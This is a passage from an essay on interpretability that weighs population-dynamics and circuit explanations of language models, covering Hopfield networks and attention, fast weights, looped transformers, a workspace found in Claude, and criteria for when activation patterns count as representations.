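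Later calculations put the limit at about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Bialek describes it as a phase transition in very large networks, like the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet, so recall collapses beyond the limit. Even below it, some attractors are not stored patterns. According to Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, the most common of these mix an odd number of memories. For example, in a mixture of three memories, each neuron might take the value it has in at least two of them.

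Hopfield wrote that his model gets its computational abilities from "simple properties of many cells rather than circuitry". He had some evidence that exact weights matter little. When he kept only the sign of each weight, a network of 100 neurons made about as many errors with nine patterns as the ordinary version did with 12. But the weights still store every memory, and Burns and Fukai prove that in networks with symmetric weights, capacity grows in proportion to the number of connections. "Circuitry" in Hopfield's sentence is therefore best read as wiring designed for a particular job, and on that reading a Sherringtonian can accept the sentence.

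### Sharper energies

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, raised the capacity by changing the energy. Let the overlap *p*·*s* be the sum of the products *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, which is *N* when the state matches the pattern perfectly. Their energy is

*E* = −(the sum over stored patterns of *F*(*p*·*s*)).

Choosing *F*(*x*) = *x*² gives the 1982 network, apart from constants. Higher powers make the best match stand out more. If the state has an overlap of 100 with one pattern and 20 with another, the first contributes 25 times as much to the energy as the second when *F* squares the overlap, and 125 times as much when *F* cubes it. With *F*(*x*) = *x*ⁿ, capacity grows as *N*ⁿ⁻¹, so a cubic network can store far more patterns than it has neurons.

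Exclusive-or is the smallest example. Krotov and Hopfield used three neurons, two for the inputs and one for the output, and stored the four correct combinations as memories. If the energy function squares the overlaps between the state and the memories, all eight states have an energy of −12, so energy doesn't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. Cubing the overlaps instead gives the four correct states an energy of −24 and the four incorrect ones +24.

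*On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) replaced the power with an exponential and proved that the capacity then grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But the network can correct fewer errors in each memory as the number of memories approaches the maximum.

### The update rule and attention

Attention works with continuous numbers. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, therefore let both the state ξ and the stored patterns be vectors of any real numbers. If the columns of a matrix *X* are the patterns *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, their energy is

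*E* = −(1/β) log(exp(β*x*₁·ξ) + exp(β*x*₂·ξ) + …) + ½ ξ·ξ + constant.

The first term is lower when the state matches a pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The number β sets how strongly the best match dominates. Differentiating gives the slope of the energy at ξ:

slope = ξ − *X* softmax(β*X*ᵀξ).

The softmax function exponentiates a list of numbers and divides by the total, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Subtracting the whole slope from ξ gives the update rule:

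ξ_new = *X* softmax(β*X*ᵀξ).

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeating this update brings the energy to that of a stationary point, where the slope is zero.

Suppose that the stored patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the state is (0.8, 0.3). Its dot products with the patterns are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.8. One update gives:

| β | Weights on the three patterns | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | (0.05, 0.34) |
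| 2 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.03 | (0.68, 0.26) |
| 10 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | (0.993, 0.007) |

At low β, the new state is close to the average of all three patterns, (0, 0.33). At high β, it is almost exactly the first pattern.

An attention head performs nearly the same calculation. As Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set it out, the head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with every available key, applies the softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average the values. The terms correspond as follows:

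| Modern Hopfield network | Attention head |
|---|---|
| State ξ | Query of the current token |
| Stored patterns inside the softmax | Keys |
| β | 1/√*d*, where *d* is the length of a key in numbers |
| Softmax weights | Attention weights |
| Stored patterns outside the softmax | Values |

With keys of 64 numbers, as in the language model BERT, β is 0.125. Such heads are not limited to averaging, because the weights also depend on the lengths of the vectors. Doubling the length of a query has the same effect on the weights as doubling β.

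Ramsauer and colleagues also prove that the capacity of their network grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the guaranteed capacity can be small at low dimensions. In one of their examples, with 75 dimensions, the formula guarantees storage of only about 11 random patterns, which is close to the limit for a 1982 Hopfield network with 75 neurons. With 200 dimensions and otherwise the same settings, it guarantees roughly 80,000.

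### What BERT's heads do

Ramsauer and colleagues classified trained heads by counting how many of a head's largest attention weights must be added to reach 0.9. For texts of 512 tokens, the broadest of the four classes contained heads with a median count above 256, and the narrowest contained those with a median of 16 or less.

In BERT, many heads in the first layers averaged over most of the text. Middle layers often had heads from the narrowest class and from the second broadest, which averages over 65 to 256 tokens. Most heads in the last layers averaged over 17 to 64 tokens. Ramsauer and colleagues suggested replacing the broadest heads with a fixed average whose weights depend only on position, which would need about 1 percent as many attention parameters.

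They also followed a smaller BERT model during training. Many heads in its middle layers became narrow after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, when the model's error dropped sharply. They asked whether this change was useful or a harmful side effect, which can't be determined from the timing alone.

The counts are informative, but they are weaker evidence about attractors than the Hopfield terms suggest. Ramsauer and colleagues describe most heads as operating in metastable states, which are attractors that average over several similar patterns. But they measured the weights used in one update, not the state that repeated updates would reach. In the example above with β = 2, two patterns are enough to reach a total weight of 0.9 on the first update. Repeating the update until the state stops changing leads to about (0, 0.65), where all three patterns are needed to reach 0.9 and the *second* pattern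 has the largest weight.

### One update on a changing landscape

Stopping after one update can be an advantage. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) trained small transformers to estimate the clean version of a noisy sample, given a prompt containing that sample and other, clean samples. If the clean vectors all have the same length and β is 1 divided by the variance of the noise, a single attention step approaches the best possible estimate as the prompt grows.

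For example, suppose each of the three patterns is equally likely to be the clean vector, the noisy vector is (0.8, 0.3), and the noise has a variance of 0.5 in each direction, so β should be 2. One update gives (0.68, 0.26), with an expected squared error of 0.47. The error would be 0.64 if the network returned the nearest pattern exactly, and 1.08 if it repeated the update until it settled. Settling into an attractor makes the estimate worse because the best estimate is a compromise between the possible answers.

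In one of the tasks, the clean samples lay in a random flat subspace. The best solution for that task multiplies by 1/3, and training came close, with weights that multiplied by 0.327.

Smart and colleagues describe the trained layer as taking one step down an energy landscape that the prompt defines. This describes attention more accurately than retrieval from a permanent store does. In Hopfield's 1982 network, learning stores the memories permanently in the weights. In a transformer, training fixes the matrices that produce keys and values, but the prompt supplies the patterns, and in a language model each new token adds another. The next layer makes new keys with different matrices, so in GPT-3, which has 96 layers, a token's vector takes only one step on each layer's landscapes.

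The separate values weaken the match further. Ramsauer and colleagues calculate values from the keys to keep the retrieved pattern in the output, but an ordinary transformer calculates them directly from the tokens. If the three patterns are keys with the values 10, 20 and 30, attention at β = 10 returns about 10.07. This number isn't a point in key space, so the update can't meaningfully be repeated from it. The energy still describes how the query selects among the keys, but not what the head adds to the residual stream.

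Each layer also has many heads, which retrieve separately in separate spaces. Even if each head lowers its own energy, it does not follow that the whole layer lowers a single energy. The correspondence between attention and Hopfield retrieval does not cover the MLPs that follow, though Krotov and Hopfield found a related one. In their 2016 model, updating the output neurons once is equivalent to running a network with one hidden layer, so an MLP can resemble a single retrieval from patterns fixed in the weights.

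An energy-based transformer would be closer to Hopfield's network if all its steps lowered one shared energy. The Hopfield layers that Ramsauer and colleagues built partly resemble that network, since they can repeat the update to find an attractor more precisely. Standard language models do not repeat the update. A Hopfieldian can still describe attention as movement through a space, but attractors explain little about a head unless one key matches the query much better than the rest, in which case one update already gets close to the attractor.

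### The same memory as a circuit

Modern Hopfield networks also have a Sherringtonian description. With a cubic energy, each weight seems to connect three neurons at once, which an ordinary synapse cannot do. Krotov and Hopfield (2020) removed this difficulty in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* by adding hidden neurons. In their network, feature neurons hold the state, memory neurons compare it with the stored patterns, and each synapse connects one feature neuron to one memory neuron.

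The example with three patterns needs two feature neurons and three memory neurons. The first memory neuron's synapses have strengths 1 and 0, so when the feature neurons are at 0.8 and 0.3, its input is 0.8. The other two memory neurons receive 0.3 and −0.8. A softmax turns these inputs into outputs, which return to the feature neurons through synapses of the same strengths. This process implements the update rule. In an attention head, each memory neuron corresponds to a token in the prompt, and its synaptic strengths correspond to that token's key.

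Krotov and Hopfield wanted a memory that could match human abilities. With one neuron per pixel, the 1982 network could store only about 573 images of 64 by 64 pixels, while a well-educated Japanese reader recognizes 3,000 to 5,000 characters. They concede that it is biologically unrealistic to require the connection between two neurons to be equally strong in both directions.

Their network can't store more patterns than it has memory neurons, so it comes close to having a grandmother cell for each memory. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network with ordinary synapses that doesn't have this limit. Its capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons, so memories can far outnumber neurons, in which case they can't each have their own.

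The energy function can also affect how widely information is spread across the stored patterns. When Krotov and Hopfield trained their 2016 model to recognize handwritten digits, low powers in the energy function spread the information about a digit over several patterns, while high powers produced prototypes, in which one pattern contained a whole digit.

A Hopfieldian could call the landscape of the feature neurons the first-level explainer and the hidden neurons second-level ones. This works best if the hidden neurons respond much faster than the feature neurons, because the current state of the features then determines what happens next, and a description can leave out the hidden circuit. If the hidden neurons are slow, the description has to include their states too, because two networks with the same feature state can evolve differently.

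### Connections that change with the input

Barack and Krakauer claim that nobody has described how a system could compute by rapidly reconfiguring its connections. They conclude that the individual nodes of a Sherringtonian system must do all the computing, which limits what the system can do.

Attention is a counterexample if the nodes are token positions. The attention weights determine how strongly each position affects another, and the model recalculates them for every input. The same trained head can connect a pronoun to one name in one sentence and to a different name in the next.

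The idea is also much older than transformers. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) traces it to 1981, when Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that a connection's effective strength is the product of a slow weight and a fast weight that depends on context. In 1991, networks began to learn by gradient descent how to set the fast weights of other networks. Barack and Krakauer's 2021 claim was therefore wrong about artificial networks.

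The link to attention is clearest without the softmax. If *q* is the current query, and *k* and *v* are the key and value of each token, the output is

sum of *v*(*k*·*q*) = (sum of *vk*ᵀ)*q* = *Wq*.

The matrix *W* contains ordinary connection weights, and each new token adds *vk*ᵀ to it. If every key equals its value, this is the learning rule of the 1982 network, except that the 1982 network has no connections from neurons to themselves.

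Von der Malsburg wanted fast weights to bind items to roles, because a set of active nodes can represent a dog, a man and biting without specifying who bit whom. In a small example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the biter and the bitten, and the values (2, 3) and (5, 1) stand for the dog and the man. Storing "the dog bit the man" gives a matrix of connections with rows (2, 5) and (3, 1), and multiplying it by the key for the biter returns (2, 3), the dog. "The man bit the dog" uses the same four vectors and differs only in the connections, which form a matrix with rows (5, 2) and (1, 3).

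Barack and Krakauer could reply that their claim was about brains. Attention doesn't show that synapses can change quickly and precisely enough to compute. Irie and Gershman relate fast weights to models of synaptic plasticity, but *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections* (2022) says that the exact role of plasticity in memory remains unclear. Their argument about brains now depends on whether synapses can change in this way, since it can no longer rest on the lack of a suitable computation.

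They could also say that attention weights are activity, because the trained parameters stay the same while the model reads a prompt. McCulloch and Pitts noticed in 1943 that loops of activity can replace "alterable synapses". This reply has some merit, but it does not restore the original argument, because attention uses only nodes and connections under either description. If the attention weights are connections, connections can change fast enough to compute, and if they are activity, fixed connections can achieve the same result with nodes that multiply their inputs.

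The argument about contents is less affected. Keys and values are vectors spread over many units, and in the example of the dog and the man, the matrix carries the content of the sentence. A Sherringtonian who uses fast weights to explain complex thoughts therefore has to stop restricting contents to single nodes. A Hopfieldian can treat the entries of the matrix as extra axes of the state space. Irie and Gershman similarly describe the changing matrix as the network's state, which in an ordinary recurrent network is a vector.

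## Where transformers differ from brains

Population explanations became popular among neuroscientists who studied recurrent networks of noisy cells, could record only a small share of those cells, and usually had their animals perform one simple task. Little of this is true of a language model. Some of the differences weaken the analogy behind representation engineering, while others strengthen it.

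### Layers as time

In a brain, the same synapses act from one moment to the next and their effects feed back into the same network, so activity can outlast its cause. As Beste and Safavi (2026) explain in *Generative AI as a transformational logic for cognitive neuroscience*, a line attractor can hold a quantity such as eye position long after the stimulus has gone. A neuroscientist who finds an attractor can infer that the state will move to it and stay there.

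A transformer applies each layer only once to each token:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + *f*ₖ(*h*ₖ).

Here *h*ₖ is the residual stream before layer *k*, and *f*ₖ is what that layer adds to it. Each layer has its own weights, so *f*ₖ differs between layers. The next layer may therefore change a state that the current layer would leave unchanged, and no state can persist past the last layer.

Because a transformer's layers can update the state differently, converging paths are weaker evidence of an attractor. Suppose the state is a single number and each layer moves it halfway toward a target. If the target is always 4, starting values of 0 and 8 become 2 and 6, then 3 and 5, then 3.5 and 4.5, and both approach an attractor at 4. If three layers instead have the targets 4, 10 and 1, the same starting values become 2 and 6, then 6 and 8, then 3.5 and 4.5. The gap shrinks just as fast, but the state would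 not stay at any value across the layers.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as time steps. They recorded the residual stream twice in each of the 32 layers, then moved the state to various points in the plane of its first two principal components. The state tended to return toward its usual path after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, but moves at the first or last layer could leave it far away. They call these dynamics "attractor-like", but layers that pull different states together would produce the same recovery without an attractor. The moves also replaced the state's components outside the plane with their averages, so a return within the plane does not show that the lost information came back.

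Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate of the residual stream against its own rate of change. The coordinates made about 11 turns on average over the layers, which they compare to unstable periodic orbits. However, anything that repeatedly rises and falls makes turns in such a plot, because it moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) similarly reports that motion between layers is not enough to determine the computation, and supplements it with readings of the state at selected depths.

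The best reply is that neighbouring layers may do much the same thing. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that a linear map can predict one layer's representations almost perfectly from the previous layer's. This evidence alone is weak support, because adding a small vector to a long one hardly changes it. If the residual stream vector has length 100 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the cosine between the old and new states is 0.999, whatever the layer computes.

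*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) offers better evidence. It describes networks that approximate a trained image model by reusing a few blocks of weights. Networks with two such blocks recovered 96 percent of the original model's accuracy in classifying images, and those with three recovered 98 percent. A forward pass might therefore consist of a few long phases, each with its own fixed rule, and the vocabulary of dynamical systems would suit each phase. But this result is about vision, and a network with similar accuracy need not compute the way the original does.

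### Transformers with loops

Some transformers do apply the same weights repeatedly. In these looped models, "attractor" can have its usual meaning. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) defines a fixed point as a state *z*\* for which

*F*(*z*\*; *x*) = *z*\*,

where *F* is the shared update and *x* is the input. In the looped model Huginn, different tokens approach such points after different numbers of updates, with only a weak relation to their position in the text. According to *Solve the Loop* (2026), the state eventually converges for the vast majority of tokens in such models. Other states follow orbits, which *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also finds in the intermediate layers of the loop.

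Loops can also help researchers study circuits. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) points out that when a vision transformer reuses one block, researchers can follow the same attention heads and neurons from step to step.

Researchers can also use looped models to test whether depth can stand in for recurrence in a global workspace. Global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available for report and reasoning, and recurrent loops are thought to sustain this workspace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a counterpart in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Its J-space consists of sparse combinations of directions, and each direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce a particular word now or later. The model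 also reasons with these representations, though their contents spread within a single forward pass rather than through recurrent loops.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call transformers' lack of autonomous recurrent activity a key difference from the brain. They add that successive layers or tokens might partly make up for it.

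Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared a standard transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, with two looped ones. Ouro-2.6B applied its 48 layers four times, and Huginn applied a core of four layers 16 times. All three had workspace-like representations, which is good evidence that such representations do not require loops. But the same interventions did not work in all three. Ouro tended to rebuild the original content in every loop, so Wang and Reid had to repeat an edit in all the remaining loops. In Huginn, edits worked only within a window of about two passes.

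Huginn's content persisted through all 16 passes, but the network received its input again on each pass and kept recomputing the content from it. A line attractor, by contrast, can hold a value after its input has gone. Persistent content is therefore weak evidence that a network, even one with loops, can hold a value without its input.

### Text as time

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) distinguishes three "clocks" in a language model, which count layers, training steps and generated tokens. Of the three, token generation is most like recurrence in a brain, because the model applies the same weights at every step and each new token becomes part of the next input.

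Attractors appear here as well. When a model repeatedly paraphrases its own paraphrase, the text soon settles into a cycle of a few versions. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these cycles persisted when the model, prompt or sampling temperature changed. The instructions can still matter, however. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that repeated paraphrasing may make texts converge in meaning while repeated negation may drive them apart, and therefore studies the whole loop. Such an attractor is a property of the model, its instructions and the text fed back to it, taken together.

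*Chaos in reason* (2026) relates generation to activations by following the hidden state of the newest token at one fixed layer. This gives a trajectory, but two texts could produce the same vector at that layer and still continue differently, because attention heads in later layers read different earlier tokens. The trajectory therefore violates the condition that the present state contain everything from the past that matters for the next one.

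Stored context also weakens the inference from memory to persistent activity. An animal that must remember a cue through a delay has to keep some trace of it in its neurons or synapses, so a neuroscientist may look for activity that persists through the delay. A transformer can instead look the cue up, since every earlier token in its context remains available to attention. A Hopfieldian can include the whole stored context in the state, which makes the trajectory complete, but the state space then gains dimensions with every token.

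### Reading and changing everything

Neuroscientists study populations of neurons partly because they usually cannot trace the connections between them. The activity they can record is also unreliable, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, because a neuron can fire differently when the same trial is repeated and its role can vary between situations. Full access to a language model, including control of its randomness, removes most of these obstacles.

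It also makes population explanations easier to test. In one experiment on the J-space, researchers replaced Claude's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked about the passage, Claude said it was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and named the franc as the currency before the euro. But when asked only to continue the text, it kept writing in Spanish. Dehaene and colleagues call this kind of intervention "a dream for neuroscientists". Unlike recordings of a population, it gives causal evidence about which behaviours depend on a pattern.

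The best reason for studying populations in models is scale. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, cite arguments that finding explanations at the finest level may be computationally infeasible in large models. In neuroscience, researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map was not enough to explain its behaviour. Vilas and colleagues add that efforts to map human brain connections also disappointed, partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to just one cognitive function and partly because the maps left too many possibilities to search without prior assumptions.

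These examples show that a list of connections is not yet an explanation. Circuits may still be the right kind of explanation, because their nodes can be attention heads or features. The argument from scale is strongest against explanations that must list individual neurons and weights, such as Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement.

### Rotating axes and sampling neurons

Barack and Krakauer claim that a trajectory does not depend on which neurons an experimenter samples. This claim may seem to fit the residual stream even better than the brain, because the stream's coordinates are not special. Real neurons, however, have thresholds that make their axes special, much like those of MLP neurons.

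Rotating the axes preserves all distances and angles, but recording only some of the axes may not. In the toy network that arranged five features as a pentagon, rotating the plane leaves the pentagon intact. But if the features lie at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, recording only the horizontal coordinate gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so the features at 72 and 288 degrees can't be told apart, and neither can those at 144 and 216.

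Sampling loses little information when many neurons carry the same few signals, as may happen in a simple laboratory task, but it loses more when a network uses every dimension to represent more features. The fact that the residual stream can be rotated freely is therefore not evidence that a sample of its coordinates would show the same trajectory.

Fernando and Guitchounts found that most coordinates of the residual stream were strongly correlated from one step to the next. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, which surprised them because the stream's coordinate axes are not supposed to be special. But correlations this high can arise just because each layer adds its output to the stream. If a layer adds an independent signal with half the variance of what is already there, the correlation is 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. The same would happen along any other axis with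 those variances. A better test of whether the original coordinates are special would compare them with randomly rotated ones.

The MLPs do have special axes, which is a reason to mention individual neurons when explaining them. Whether to use neurons or directions may therefore depend on which part of the transformer is being explained. The claim about sampling the brain has no close equivalent of this dependence.

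### One task or almost any text

If simple laboratory tasks, such as repeatedly reaching for one of eight targets, help keep a monkey's neural activity low-dimensional, there is less reason to expect a few dimensions to describe a language model, which may process poems, contracts and computer programs. Fernando and Guitchounts suspect that even the low-dimensional paths they found reflect the relative simplicity of encoding ordinary Wikipedia text.

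Activity that is simple within each text can still be complex across many texts. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent directions and uses 25 at a time. If we know which directions are active, 25 numbers are enough to describe any one state. But different texts use different directions, so an analysis of many texts could find as many as 1,000 dimensions. The J-space is similar. Dehaene and colleagues report that about 25 concepts can be active at once, which may amount to only about six coherent ideas, but the method supplies a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary.

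He and colleagues connect this to a difference in methods. Neuroscientists who reduce the dimensionality of recordings usually look for fewer underlying factors than neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to find features, look for more factors than the population has dimensions. The two methods can be compatible, since both try to find what drives the activity, but interpretability researchers cannot simply assume that the number of factors is small.

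A Hopfieldian can reply that researchers can narrow the task. The curves for days of the week and for characters in a line, for example, emerged from text about those things. He et al. suggest borrowing methods that search for dimensions tied to known variables, for instance to separate grammar from meaning. This is a good way to study one variable, but it does not show that the same few dimensions play the same role in other texts. For this reason, Vilas et al. want researchers to test explanations under both natural and controlled conditions.

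### Wiring, noise and learning rules

Long connections take up space and energy in a brain, so maintaining a pathway that did nothing would be wasteful. The existence of a pathway is therefore some evidence that it has a function. Evolution may also have favoured modules because they save energy and can change without disturbing the rest of the system. If synapses learn mainly from local signals, that might make brains more modular too.

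A standard transformer has no such pressures. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce one overall error, and nothing penalises a connection between distant coordinates more than one between neighbours. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a "seemingly deep divide" between transformers and natural systems whose parts interact locally. Without these pressures, one nonzero weight is little evidence of a dedicated pathway, which weakens a Sherringtonian inference. Researchers can add them, however. Some have given networks a layout in physical space to encourage modules, and Gao and colleagues restricted their transformers to few connections.

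Neurons are noisy, so brains benefit from encoding the same signal in many of them. If 100 neurons carry a signal with independent noise, their average has a tenth of the noise of a single neuron. A model whose units always give the same output for the same input does not need this redundancy. Superposition may still spread its information over many units, but for a different reason. Hopfieldians therefore cannot infer from the brain's redundancy that a model will be equally redundant.

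Brains also have many cell types, while the neurons in an MLP all follow the same simple rule. The original version of global workspace theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections. The J-space has no such neurons, and its directions share their units with other content. Dehaene and colleagues think the brain's physical constraints probably favoured dedicated cells. In this case, the function carried over from brains to models much better than its cellular implementation. This fits the Hopfieldian view, but a Sherringtonian algorithm can also leave out cell types as long as it keeps the nodes and connections.

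### The case for borrowing anyway

He et al. argue that neuroscience can still help because both fields try to explain complex behaviour by the joint activity of many simple parts. Neuroscientists have worked on this problem for longer, so interpretability researchers can learn from their mistakes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes that the exchange go both ways, with neuroscientists also using interpretability methods.

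One such mistake is to treat finding a part as explaining what it does. Vilas and colleagues cite research on how language models recall facts, which found that locating the layers that carry a fact did not show where researchers could successfully edit it. They suggest specifying the steps of a computation before looking for the parts that carry them out. For example, to complete "The capital of France is", a model might raise the scores of words related to France and of words related to capitals, then add the two. If each relation is worth 2 points, "wine" and "Rome" each get 2 and "Paris" gets 4. Researchers can then predict which MLP vectors should respond to "France" and which words those vectors should promote.

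Vilas and colleagues also recommend severe tests, which would probably expose a proposed mechanism if it were wrong. One way to check a method is to apply it to a system whose design is already known. Researchers can test a borrowed method on the model itself, which reduces much of the worry about differences between brains and transformers. These tests do not check borrowed conclusions, such as the claim that population explanations are superior.

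The workspace research is the best recent example of successful borrowing from neuroscience. Dehaene and colleagues proposed several tests based on research on people and animals, and the Anthropic researchers adapted them for Claude. In one, a passage implied a country without naming it, and Claude had to name the country or avoid naming it. Removing the country's representation from early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but Claude failed to avoid the name about five times as often. In another test, the first word of a sequence determined the last. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

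The theory gave researchers a reason to look for the effects these experiments revealed. However, the experiments support borrowing a theory of function and its tests more than borrowing either view of what explains cognition. Wang and Reid's results weigh against assuming that methods also transfer. An edit that works in one architecture can fail in another that performs a similar function, so researchers have to recheck their tools for each type of model.

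### Which differences favour which view

Differences in access and scale mainly affect what researchers can find out, so they matter more for research strategy than for what explains a model's behaviour. The differences in time and axes affect the explanation itself. For example, if each layer follows its own rule, an account of how the state moves has to include what the different layers do.

| Difference from brains | Favours | Reason |
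|---|---|---|
| Each layer has its own weights | Circuits | One rule of motion does not cover the whole forward pass |
| The context stays available | Circuits | A head can retrieve a past item without a persistent state |
| Researchers can read and change every part | Circuits | Missing data no longer prevents researchers from tracing connections |
| Large models have billions of weights | Populations | An explanation that lists individual weights may be too long to find or use |
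| The residual stream has no special axes | Populations | Directions mean more than single coordinates |
| Connections have no physical cost | Populations | A single weight is little evidence of a dedicated pathway |
| Models handle almost any text | Neither | Manifolds may need more dimensions, and circuits more parts |
| Units have no noise or varied cell types | Neither | Models lose one reason for population codes, but also the cells that define many brain circuits |

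## When an activation pattern counts as a representation

The Hopfieldian view explains cognition in terms of representations, so a direction in a language model's activations belongs in a Hopfieldian explanation only if it is a representation. Machine-learning researchers call almost any activation vector a representation, but Barack and Krakauer use the word much more narrowly, and their case against circuits depends on that narrower sense.

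### Five conditions

For Barack and Krakauer, a pattern of activity in a system is a representation if it meets five conditions:

1. It has content, meaning that it is about something.
2. It is open to evaluation, for instance as true, accurate or successful.
3. It can occur without its usual cause.
4. It can combine with other representations in systematic ways.
5. The system produces it and uses it to generate behaviour.

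The third condition excludes a lot of familiar evidence. Activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the visual system, differs between a picture of an aeroplane and a picture of something else. Barack and Krakauer doubt that such recordings are enough, because a picture caused the activity every time. They would want to see the pattern when someone plans a trip, imagines the flight or tells a story about last summer's holiday. In their view, the area may contain representations, but nobody has yet gathered the right evidence.

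### Criteria for language models

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when a model's activations represent a property of its input, such as whether a noun is singular. She proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use this information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She includes the last because researchers also want to explain errors. If the language model BERT classifies the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, someone might suggest that it misidentified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

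Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask the narrower question of when an internal state resembles a belief. They propose four criteria, each a matter of degree. Accuracy requires the state to track truth where the model should know the answer. Coherence requires the state to be consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations of statements. Uniformity requires the model to encode truth the same way in every subject. Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output.

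| Barack and Krakauer | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Information | Accuracy |
| Evaluability | Misrepresentation | No separate criterion |
| Occurrence without the usual cause | None | None |
| Systematic combination | None | Coherence |
| Production and use | Use | Use |
| None | None | Uniformity |

The rows match only roughly. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it, so carrying information is not enough for having content. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate misrepresentation condition redundant in their case, because anything that represents truth can assign a claim the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

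*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a more lenient tradition, in which carrying information may be enough for representation. By this measure, language models clearly have representations. But a Hopfieldian can't rely on that standard, because a network may carry plenty of information that doesn't affect its behaviour and so can't explain it.

### Why decoding does not show use

Harding explains what a researcher learns when a probe succeeds in reading a property from activations. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation vector, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

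*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the initial uncertainty about *Z* and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once *h* is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the statements in a test are true, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about truth.

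Decoding information from an activation pattern leaves open whether the rest of the network receives any of it. Lee de Wit and colleagues raised this objection to brain imaging in 2016, arguing that information exists relative to a receiver and that an experimenter who decodes a scan is a different receiver from the neurons downstream. Kaplan, who had helped formulate the mapping requirement for dynamical models, later joined Brendan Ritchie and Colin Klein in rejecting what they called the "decoder's dictum", the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern represents. They suggested checking whether the decoded pattern also predicts behaviour, for instance whether people respond faster to stimuli that lie farther from the classifier's boundary. This test is better but still correlational. The risk of being misled grows with the power of the probe, and *Representation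 Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that a complex probe may find features that the network doesn't use.

Harding's own test is to intervene on *h*, reducing its information about the property while leaving it otherwise unchanged, and check whether the model does worse. Both reducing the information and leaving the rest unchanged are difficult. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and prefers "waves" to "wave". If it relies on whether the nouns are singular or plural, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same activations may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, and the intervention could change the model's preference by damaging that structure instead.

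Harding also requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every plausible decoder, not just to one probe. Suppose two coordinates both equal +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, and a probe reads only the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero reduces that probe to guessing, but the model can still read the second and choose the right verb. A researcher who sees the probe fail while the verbs stay correct might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammatical number. Harding leaves open exactly which decoders are plausible.

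### A microprocessor as a test of the methods

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings are fully known, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. They simulated the chip transistor by transistor and treated three video games as its behaviours.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first removed transistors one at a time, as in a lesion study. A little under half made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games from starting. Some stopped only one game, but this doesn't make any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each contributes to a simple operation that one game needed and the others did not. Some transistors also appeared to have tuning curves for the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they don't compute brightness.

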